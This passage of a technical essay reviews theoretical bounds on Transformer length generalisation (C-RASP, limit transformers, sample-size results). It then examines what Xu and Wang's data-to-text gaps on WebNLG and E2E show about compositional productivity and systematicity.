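This C-RASP program works for any number of facts. Real texts have no M symbols, so a model would have to infer which facts it had covered. The rule "stop after 30 words" can also be written as a C-RASP program, with one count and one comparison. A model that can express the right rule therefore won't necessarily learn it from short examples.

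Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner receives the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses a Transformer that fits all of them exactly and is nearly the simplest that does. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the size of the weights, the numerical precision, and how much attention depends on positions that are far apart. If a C-RASP program with limited use of positions can solve the task, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen Transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the maximum training length.

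The proof works by elimination. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough for the learner to choose, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough for every wrong algorithm to have made a mistake, only correct ones remain. To compare algorithms across input lengths, Huang and colleagues represent them as "limit transformers", mathematical objects that accept inputs of any length and are not themselves trained.

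The conjecture concerns ordinary training, while the theorem assumes complete data and a perfect search for a simple solution. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, an extension that assumes a similar idealised learner but also allows the vocabulary to grow. That would matter for sets of facts, since larger inputs often contain new names.

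Despite these assumptions, C-RASP predicts the results of ordinary training well. Huang and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages, and the Transformers generalised on all 13. They proved that no such program exists for the other four, and the Transformers failed on those. One of the four consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b, which an automaton needs only two states to recognise. The researchers chose training settings by performance up to length 100, so they didn't select the models on short inputs alone.

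In the same experiments, models could copy longer strings if no symbol occurred twice, but not if symbols repeated. When every symbol is different, a model can find the next one by looking up what followed the current symbol in the input. With repeats, this lookup has several possible answers. Triples about one person repeat that person's name, but a model describing them doesn't have to copy the whole input in order, so the copying failure doesn't apply directly.

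According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), Transformers can in principle solve all the tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, but length generalisation on those tasks varies in line with C-RASP. The theorem can't be used to work out how long the training inputs must be, because its proof gives no value for N₀.

### How large the threshold must be

Chen and colleagues calculated thresholds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program. A one-layer program answers yes if

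a × (number of ones) − b × (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, it checks whether more than half the symbols are ones. Training on all strings up to a length proportional to T² is enough to identify any such program, so doubling T quadruples the bound.

A two-layer program has K heads, each of which checks at every position whether the share of ones so far is above some fraction. The second layer takes a weighted sum of how often each check succeeded and compares it with a limit. For these programs, the bound is T raised to a power that grows in proportion to K. If that power were exactly K, with T = 10 the bound would be 10 for one head and 1,000 for three. Chen and colleagues suspect that some growth of this kind is unavoidable but haven't proved it. They ran no experiments, and they leave open how to treat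 a model that generalises only to somewhat longer inputs.

#### Approximate answers

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, allow small errors. They ask when two limit transformers whose outputs differ by at most ε on all short inputs must also be close on long ones. They argue that a short input can often stand in for a long one. For instance, if a task depends only on the share of a's, a string of 10,000 symbols with 6,180 a's (61.8%) has nearly the same answer as a string of 21 symbols with 13 a's (61.9%). With only eight symbols, the closest possible share is 62.5%. Longer training inputs therefore allow closer matches and smaller errors.

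For one-layer models with finite precision, they prove that a training length proportional to the larger of these two quantities is enough:

- 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest difference between attention scores that matters
- L² Δ⁷ S⁶ τ² / ε², where L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period after which position vectors repeat, S is the vocabulary size and τ is the distance over which attention depends on relative position

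Halving the permitted error multiplies the second quantity by four, and doubling the vocabulary size, S, multiplies it by 64. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, S⁶ alone is about 7 × 10^26, so the formula is useless for choosing a training size, though it does show what makes a task harder. Izzo and colleagues expect the first quantity to be larger than the training size needed in practice.

They also prove a bound on the average error that requires short and long inputs to resemble each other. If long inputs can contain tokens that never occur in short ones, no training length is enough. WebNLG has a mild form of this problem, because its largest inputs cover only a few topics.

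For two-layer models with unlimited precision, the bound on the training size needed is a power of C/ε, where C grows exponentially with some of the first layer's weights. The exponent is at least 3 and is larger when the model distinguishes only slightly between nearby positions.

Izzo and colleagues tested these predictions by training one-layer and two-layer Transformers on synthetic tasks, such as averaging every p-th symbol. For a fixed training length, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer. This plateau fell gradually as the training length increased, and it was higher for tasks that are more complex under the theory.

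#### No computable bound for two layers

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that unrestricted C-RASP has no computable bound, even with two layers. Their proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs. To represent 3 × 2 = 6, for example, they use a string like

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

which has three x's, two y's and six z's. A program can check the pattern by comparing counts. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at each Y, the z's and Z's must be equal in number. Further rules fix the order of the symbols. Combining such checks gives a program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution to the whole equation.

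The program accepts no strings if the equation has no solution, and only very long ones if the equation has only a very large solution. With a computable bound, we would know how far to search before concluding that no solution exists, but the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for every equation.

The result carries over to Transformers that round numbers outside attention but not inside it. If they round inside attention too, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model. Yang and colleagues show that this exponential growth can't be avoided in the worst case. A one-layer Transformer with p bits of precision can check whether a string has at least 2^p a's. The shortest string it accepts has 1,024 symbols when p = 10 and 1,048,576 when p = 20. On all shorter strings, it gives the same answers as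 a model that always answers no. "Mention the first million facts" is hard to rule out for the same reason, because writing it down takes only a few more digits than "mention the first four facts".

These results are consistent with the earlier bounds, which cover narrower classes. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues can't compare a count with a constant, as in "at most four more a's than b's". Izzo and colleagues require that small changes in a layer's input cause only small changes in its output, so their models can't make the abrupt comparisons that C-RASP uses.

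Yang and colleagues suggest that Transformers fail to generalise in practice partly because they need extremely long training inputs. This is possible, but their proof concerns the hardest tasks in a very large class. It doesn't show that an ordinary task such as listing facts needs long inputs. A learner that favours suitable rules may succeed with short ones.

In a 2021 addition experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters that trained on 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers led to some success at 60 digits, and beyond a certain amount of data, adding more made little difference. This pattern resembles a threshold that depends more on the length of the training examples than on model size.

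### A few long examples or many short ones

The bounds above assume training on every input up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also considers how many examples a learner needs when it receives only a random sample.

Henry and colleagues study Transformers with any number of layers, fixed precision and no position encodings. Such a Transformer behaves like an automaton that can stay in a state but never return to one it has left. For example, an automaton of this kind can check whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred by moving one step forward at each new letter and never moving back. The automaton can change state only a limited number of times, so a long enough string can show everything the model will ever do. Henry and colleagues prove that two models that agree on all strings up to a length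 C agree on all strings, and they calculate C from the sizes of the two models and the alphabet.

Random strings of length C rarely contain every letter, though. The table gives the chance that a random string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet, and the expected number of such strings in 9,000 symbols of training data.

| String length | Strings in 9,000 symbols | Chance of all 15 letters | Expected complete strings |
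|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 600 | 0.0003% | 0.002 |
| 30 | 300 | 9% | 26 |
| 45 | 200 | 48% | 95 |
| 75 | 120 | 92% | 110 |
| 150 | 60 | 99.95% | 60 |

A learner given 600 strings of length 15 would almost certainly receive no complete strings. If it were given 120 strings of length 75, which have the same total length, about 110 would be complete. Making the strings longer than 75 would only reduce the number of examples.

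The main theorem has the same shape. With high probability, the error rate on strings of any length from K upwards is at most

s/(s − 1) × B / (n × a(K))

where n is the number of training strings, K is their maximum length, s is the alphabet size and B depends mainly on the sizes of the models. The factor a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. If K is below C, a(K) is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, whatever the number of examples. With s = 2 and C = 10, a(K) rises from 0.1% at K = 10 to 59% at K = 20. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Going beyond K = 20 can't even halve it again.

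Henry and colleagues trained Transformers in the usual way on three families of tasks: detecting alternating blocks of letters, checking whether every letter has occurred, and listing which letters have followed the current one. They tested on strings five times longer than those in training. More complex tasks needed longer training strings and more of them, but the size of the trained model mattered little. Longer training strings often greatly reduced the number needed. The results include only runs that reached perfect training accuracy.

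This agrees with the results for T5 on WebNLG, where a small training set with inputs of every size worked better than a larger set of small inputs, and with the LongWriter experiment, where a few long examples were enough to lengthen the outputs. Neither experiment tests the theorem, because neither model met its assumptions. The cost of writing an example can also grow faster than its length, so the best use of an annotation budget may differ from the best use of a fixed number of tokens.

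### Guaranteed thresholds and gradual averages

The bounds grow at very different rates:

| Work | What it covers | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Automata with up to c states | 2c − 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Context-free grammars | Finite, but no computable bound |
| Chen and colleagues | Restricted one-layer C-RASP | Proportional to T² |
| Chen and colleagues | Restricted two-layer C-RASP | T to a power proportional to K |
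| Izzo and colleagues | One-layer limit transformers, error ε | Proportional to 1/ε², above a minimum length |
| Yang and colleagues | C-RASP with two or more layers | Finite, but no computable bound |
| Yang and colleagues | Transformers that round inside attention | Exponential in model size |
| Henry and colleagues | Fixed-precision Transformers, random sample | A multiple of C, with enough examples |

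Most of these results give a length beyond which a learner is certain to succeed. The fine-tuning studies instead report average scores that change gradually with the threshold. The two are compatible, because a guarantee of success above some length doesn't imply total failure below it.

An average can also hide a sharp limit. Imagine a model that mentions only the first N facts, where N is its training threshold, so that it doesn't generalise to larger inputs at all. With equal numbers of test inputs of sizes 1 to 7, its scores would be:

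| N | Texts with every fact | Share of all facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 46% |
| 3 | 43% | 64% |
| 4 | 57% | 79% |
| 5 | 71% | 89% |
| 6 | 86% | 96% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

Both scores rise smoothly, although the model's behaviour on any one input changes abruptly. The second score also rises more slowly as N grows, which could look like improving generalisation.

T5 didn't follow this rule on WebNLG, since on seen topics a threshold of four triples gave nearly the same OK-percent as training on every size. More plausibly, different inputs require different abilities, such as writing a second sentence or attaching a clause to a university's name, and each ability needs a different training size. If most of these abilities need no more than four triples, the average OK-percent would rise quickly and then level off, as it did. Henry and colleagues' bound has a similar shape, but so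 do many other curves, and four thresholds are too few to tell them apart.

Izzo and colleagues offer another explanation, in which errors shrink gradually even on a single task. Their one-layer result implies that, above the minimum length, quadrupling the training length halves the upper bound on the error. The gaps Xu and Wang measured can't be used to test this, because other features of their training sets changed along with N.

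### Why the bounds don't cover fine-tuned models

In the theorems, training length means the length of the longest input in all of the training data, including pretraining, so a model like Llama-2-13b may have passed the theoretical threshold before fine-tuning. None of the bounds covers a model that trains first on long sequences and then on a few hundred short examples.

The idealised learners also choose among all rules that fit the training data. Some pick a simple rule, while the learner in the main theorem of Henry and colleagues draws a set of weights at random from those that fit. Fine-tuning instead makes small changes to existing weights, so the result depends on which rules are close to what the model already does. The rule "mention every fact" may be close for a model that has processed many complete descriptions, but "write one sentence" may be close too.

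Most of the theorems also assume one correct output for each input, often just yes or no, whereas people can describe the same facts in many ways and sometimes leave one out. Length in the theorems means the number of symbols, not the number of facts. Several theorems assume either no position encodings or particular forms of them. The limit transformers of Huang and colleagues scale attention with the logarithm of the input length, which standard models don't do. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers.

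The identification problem itself does carry over to fine-tuning, because it doesn't depend on how a model learns.

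## What a gap shows about compositional generalisation

Xu and Wang interpret their gaps as a deficiency in productivity, the ability to handle inputs larger than any in training. They don't set out the reasoning step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. A model that had learned the parts and the rule for combining them would handle any number of parts.
2. The fine-tuned models do worse on large inputs when their training set contains none.
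3. Therefore the models have not fully learned the rule.

The second premise holds at a threshold of three facts, where all six models had a gap on both datasets. The first premise is in doubt, and the gap may not come from the number of parts.

### Where the first premise comes from

The link between rules and unlimited ability comes from a debate about human minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units without structured symbols. Because people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences with only a finite brain, they concluded that people must build up the meaning of a sentence by applying rules to its parts.

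Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that unlimited ability requires a rule. The first premise above is the converse, that having the rule is enough for unlimited ability, and it doesn't follow from their argument. Someone can know how to multiply and still get a 20-digit multiplication wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept cases like this because they think what people can do depends on memory and attention as well as knowledge. They could accept the first premise only for an idealised model with unlimited resources.

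*Compositionality decomposed* turned the idea into a test in which neural networks train on short inputs and then receive longer ones. It also warns that when a model trained on natural data fails, the data may not have contained enough evidence for the rule. This concern applies to WebNLG because people usually describe one or two facts in a single sentence, so small inputs contain little evidence about when to start a second one. A model could learn everything its examples show without learning when to start a second sentence, which is a mild form of the identification problem from the theory of length generalisation.

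Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, gives a formal definition of productivity. Let A be a set of inputs, and let prod_n(A) be everything that the parts in A can form with at most n applications of the rules. A model is ε-n-productive over A if

accuracy on A − accuracy on the rest of prod_n(A) ≤ ε

For example, suppose A contains inputs of up to three facts and n allows up to seven. A model that gets 90% right on A and 75% on the rest loses 0.15, so it is productive for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.1. Productivity in this sense depends on how much accuracy the model loses, not on whether it has the rule.

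The definition compares a model's results on small and large inputs, so it includes the effect of input size itself. T5-large missed facts more often in larger inputs even after training on every size, so it would count as unproductive for any small ε.

Duneau calls a language productive only if it has infinitely many sentences. E2E inputs don't form such a language, because they draw on only 45 attribute-value pairs. In that dataset, "any number of parts" is limited to not much more than seven.

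### Whether a model can fail and still have the rule

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they manage to do on a given occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for the distinction is that people understand difficult sentences better when they have more time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper, none of which teaches them any grammar.

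Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponents had pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand a line from the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, although it also attaches clause after clause. They wrote that an opponent who wanted to show that people lack the general ability to understand repeated nesting would have to show that people can't understand any sentences that contain it.

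Griffiths and colleagues apply similar reasoning to neural networks, distinguishing the ability to produce new sentences from the ability to handle an unlimited number of them. Language models clearly have the first ability, since about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. On the second, they acknowledge that many networks fail on long sequences. But people fail on some too, and researchers have greatly improved networks' results with special position encodings and with meta-learning, in which a network practises generalising on many small learning problems. They conclude that networks can be productive to a large degree, at least in some situations. They add that hallucinations show that this ability is less robust for meaning than for grammar, and meaning matters most in data-to-text generation.

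*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a criterion for when a failure counts against an ability: it does so only if no other explanation is better. It lists three alternatives, taken from work by Millière and Rathkopf, and each has a plausible counterpart in data-to-text:

- The task may make extra demands. A model has to decide when to end the text as well as describe the facts.
- The model may run into computational limits. Its attention might spread over too many facts.
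- Another process may interfere. A habit of writing short texts could override a tendency to mention everything.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that Xu and Wang compared each model with another version of itself. Both versions have the same number of weights and receive the same inputs, so a fixed limit on memory or computation affects them equally. The gap must therefore come from something that only one version learned.

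The reply rules out fixed limits, but training need not have taught the Visible-trained version the rule. The model may instead have learned to focus its attention better among seven facts, or to keep writing after the first sentence. People who practise long multiplication also become more accurate without learning a new rule.

The gaps are weak evidence against productivity by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, because models trained on small inputs often succeed on larger ones. The Llama model stated six attributes of Browns Cambridge after training on inputs with at most three, and most Invisible scores were within two points of the Visible ones. T5-base provides stronger evidence against productivity. After training on inputs with at most two facts, it omitted at least two facts from nearly all its texts about five or more.

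#### Equivalents of pencil and paper

If a model succeeds when given help but no further training, its earlier failure was probably one of performance rather than competence. Du and colleagues found that longer inputs lowered accuracy even when they masked all the irrelevant tokens, so that the model could attend only to the relevant ones. As a remedy, they have the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

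Writing out more reasoning doesn't always help. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), accuracy dropped steeply as inputs got longer, even for simple classes of formal language. Some models, such as Qwen3-235B, wrote some of the longest reasoning but were only moderately accurate.

Random splitting greatly reduced T5's omissions without retraining, but it isn't comparable to giving a person pencil and paper. The person would still have to know how to use them, whereas here an outside program divided up the facts and joined the sentences. The result shows that T5 could combine a few facts, but not that it had a rule for combining any number of them.

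Researchers can also look for competence in a model's probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that can't answer a test in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. For Elliot See, researchers could take the Invisible-trained model's text and add either the university's affiliation or a repeat of his birthplace in about as many words. If the model assigns the affiliation a clearly higher probability, it has kept track of the missing fact.

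Early stopping was not the main cause of failure on the string-editing task in *Compositionality decomposed*. If a network had only stopped too early, its wrong output would be contained in the correct answer. This was true of 22% of wrong outputs for the recurrent network, 6% for the convolutional network and 8% for the Transformer.

### Larger inputs are also new combinations

A model trained on inputs of at most three facts can't have seen any combination of five, even if it has seen every pair and every set of three within it. Tests of productivity use larger inputs than any in training, so they always involve new combinations too. Researchers can test systematicity separately, using new combinations of a familiar size.

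Researchers can reduce the overlap by including every pair of facts from a large test input in at least one small training input. Seven three-fact inputs are enough to cover all 21 pairs in a seven-fact input, with each pair occurring exactly once. Xu and Wang required only that each fact occur in training.

Models that perform similarly on productivity can differ more on systematicity. Duneau trained two kinds of model, one based on quantum circuits and the other on ordinary neural networks, to answer questions about short stories. They scored within 5% of each other on productivity but differed by at least 10% on systematicity.

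### Xu and Wang's test of new combinations

Xu and Wang call each fact an atom and built two training sets, Atom and Combination, to test systematicity. Both sets contain every atom in the test inputs, with the same total number of occurrences and in similar proportions. No Atom input contains two atoms that occur together in a test input, whereas Combination inputs contain 1,969 such pairs on WebNLG and 2,670 on E2E.

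Xu and Wang built the Atom set by picking a candidate test input at random and finding all the training inputs that shared exactly one fact with it. If these training inputs together covered all the candidate's facts, Xu and Wang added them to Atom and blocked any input that shared two or more facts with the candidate. They built the Combination set by copying Atom and replacing groups of its inputs with blocked ones. The test sets have 2,360 inputs for WebNLG and 156 for E2E.

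The table gives PARENT scores, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | WebNLG, Atom | WebNLG, Combination | Gap | E2E, Atom | E2E, Combination | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 66.14 | 66.54 | 0.40 | 49.19 | 52.76 | 3.57 |
| BART-large | 64.44 | 64.80 | 0.36 | 50.49 | 52.63 | 2.14 |
| GPT-2-large | 63.98 | 64.93 | 0.95 | 51.82 | 52.95 | 1.13 |
| T5-11b | 68.93 | 69.07 | 0.14 | 53.78 | 54.72 | 0.94 |
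| Mistral-7b | 66.87 | 67.09 | 0.22 | 53.06 | 54.22 | 1.16 |
| Llama-2-13b | 65.87 | 66.18 | 0.31 | 51.28 | 53.35 | 2.07 |

The gaps average 0.4 points on WebNLG and 1.8 on E2E. Five of the six E2E gaps are statistically significant at the 5% level. On WebNLG, only GPT-2-large's gap is significant at that level, and T5-11b's isn't significant even at the 10% level.

The average size gaps at N = 3 were 1.4 points on WebNLG and 1.8 on E2E. It's tempting to conclude that new sizes are harder than new combinations on WebNLG and equally hard on E2E, but the two tests don't share a scale:

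- They use different test inputs. On E2E, Combination-trained models scored about 53 and Visible-trained models about 63 at N = 3, so a point may not mean the same in both tests.
- The size test matched the total number of data units, while the combination test matched only the atoms. The E2E Atom set has nearly twice as many data units in total as the Combination set, and this extra practice may have narrowed the gap.
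- Nobody knows how many unfamiliar pairs are equivalent to one extra fact. The amount of relevant practice in the Visible and Combination sets also differs.

Input sizes also differ in the combination test, where Combination inputs average 2.5 facts on WebNLG and 5.1 on E2E, compared with 2.0 and 4.0 for Atom inputs. Some of the systematicity gap may therefore come from practice with larger inputs, just as some of the productivity gap may come from practice with combinations.

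The two tests on the string-editing task are easier to compare, because both measure the share of exactly correct outputs. The Transformer got 92% right on ordinary inputs, 72% on inputs with new pairs of operations, and 50% on inputs with more operations than in training. The size effect alone would have lowered the last figure to about 83%, which leaves a drop of roughly 33 points for the new sizes, compared with 20 for the new pairs. The comparison is still imperfect, because only four pairs were new, whereas all the large inputs were of sizes not seen in training.

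### What one point of PARENT can mean

Xu and Wang's examples show that a model can combine all the parts of an input and still get a very low score, although the argument treats a lower score as a failure to combine them. One test input lists Spain as the origin of the dish ajoblanco, along with the country's leader, language, currency and people. The Atom-trained Llama model put all of this into a single sentence, ending with a description of Spain as a place where "the Euro is the currency and Spaniards live". The sentence is awkward but includes every fact. It scored 8.43, while the Combination-trained version's more fluent text scored 62.93. In a similar E2E example, three short, complete sentences about a restaurant scored 24.93, while a single smooth one scored 59.89.

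In these examples, omissions went with smaller drops in score than the awkward sentence about Spain did. The score fell from 73.90 to 56.98 when a text left out the main ingredient of the dish ayam penyet, and by 12 points when the text about Elliot See had an omission. An average gap of one point could therefore mean that one text in 12 has an omission like the one in the See text, or that one in 55 is as awkward as the sentence about Spain.

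Xu and Wang describe the problems in the combination test mainly as stiff wording, and those in the size test as omissions and hallucinations. If that holds for all the outputs, similar gaps on the two tests reflect different failures. Stiff wording is poor evidence of a missing rule, and omissions are better evidence. A model that lists every fact using the same pattern is applying a general rule, though a less elegant one than a person would use.

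### Whether tests of compositional generalisation agree

If these tests measured one underlying ability, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) checked this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* for six modelling approaches: two LSTMs, a Transformer, T5, BART and a parser designed for compositional generalisation. They used 18 training-test splits across four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider (a collection of database questions written by people).

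For each pair of splits, Kendall's tau measures how similar the two rankings of the six approaches are. Six approaches form 15 pairs. To calculate tau, subtract the number of pairs ranked in opposite orders on the two splits from the number ranked in the same order, then divide the result by 15. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The average rank correlation between two splits was 0.22, which means that they ranked about 61% of pairs of approaches in the same order. Retraining the same approaches with different random seeds gave a correlation of 0.76 on the same split, so noise explains only part of the disagreement between splits. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Five of those ten included an ordinary random split, so an ordinary test sometimes predicted the ranking on a compositional test better than another compositional test did.

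Sun and colleagues also compared the four splits that test greater length:

| Length splits | Agreement (tau) |
|---|---|
| COGS and GeoQuery | 0.54 |
| COGS and Spider | 0.26 |
| GeoQuery and Spider | 0.23 |
| COGS and SCAN | 0.01 |
| SCAN and Spider | 0.01 |
| GeoQuery and SCAN | −0.09 |

Good results on longer inputs in one dataset are a poor guide to results in another. BART, for example, got 36% right on GeoQuery's length split, second only to T5, but scored lowest on Spider's, at 7%. Averaged over all types of split, agreement was higher between datasets written by people (0.54) than between synthetic ones (0.22).

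In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced some words in three of the splits with made-up strings. The pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while those of the models without pretraining did not. Some of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining parts may therefore come from having seen the words in pretraining.

Unlike these datasets, Xu and Wang's are data-to-text, and the same calculation works for their results. Ranking their six models by size gap at N = 3 gives an agreement of 0.60 between WebNLG and E2E, and so does ranking them by Invisible score. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about 7% of the time. Agreement between the size gaps and the combination gaps is 0.47 on WebNLG and −0.20 on E2E, where BART-large had the smallest size gap but the second-largest combination gap. With only six models this is weak evidence, but it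 doesn't support the idea that both tests measure the same ability.

### A missing rule or an ordinary shift in the data

Models usually do worse on data that differ in any way from their training data. T5-base, trained on WebNLG inputs of every size, had a PARENT score of 62 on familiar topics and 52 on new ones. This drop is several times the average size gap in Xu and Wang's test. The comparison is loose because the models and test inputs differ, but an ordinary shift in the data could cause a gap of one or two points.

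The model may instead have learned a rule that works only for small inputs, such as "write one sentence". *Compositionality decomposed* points out that any model that handles new inputs must have learned some way of recombining parts, so the important question is whether it learned the intended way.

If the gap comes from an ordinary shift away from the training data, other shifts should do similar harm. A model trained on three facts with short names should have trouble with three facts with very long names, and a model trained only on large inputs should have trouble with single facts. If the model instead lacks a rule for larger inputs, there is no reason to expect either problem, but the gap should remain even when researchers match the small and large inputs on tokens, text length, familiar pairs and everything else except the number of facts.

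The two explanations also differ on where errors begin. A rule that stops at three facts should cause a sudden rise in omissions at four, and raising the threshold to four should move that rise to five. With an ordinary shift, performance should decline gradually as inputs get further from the training sizes. Xu and Wang report only one average for all inputs above the threshold, so their results fit either pattern.

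T5-base's estimated shortfall in OK-percent was about 60 points per input above the threshold when the threshold was two, and about 9 when it was four. Most inputs above a threshold of two have three to five facts, so they exceed it by one to three, just as inputs of five to seven facts exceed a threshold of four. Since the distance from the training sizes is similar, the much larger shortfall at two suggests that the model trained on one or two facts lacked something it could learn from examples with three and four facts, such as how to write a second sentence. The larger models at N = 3 had been trained on inputs of up to three facts, and an ordinary shift is enough to explain their much smaller gaps.
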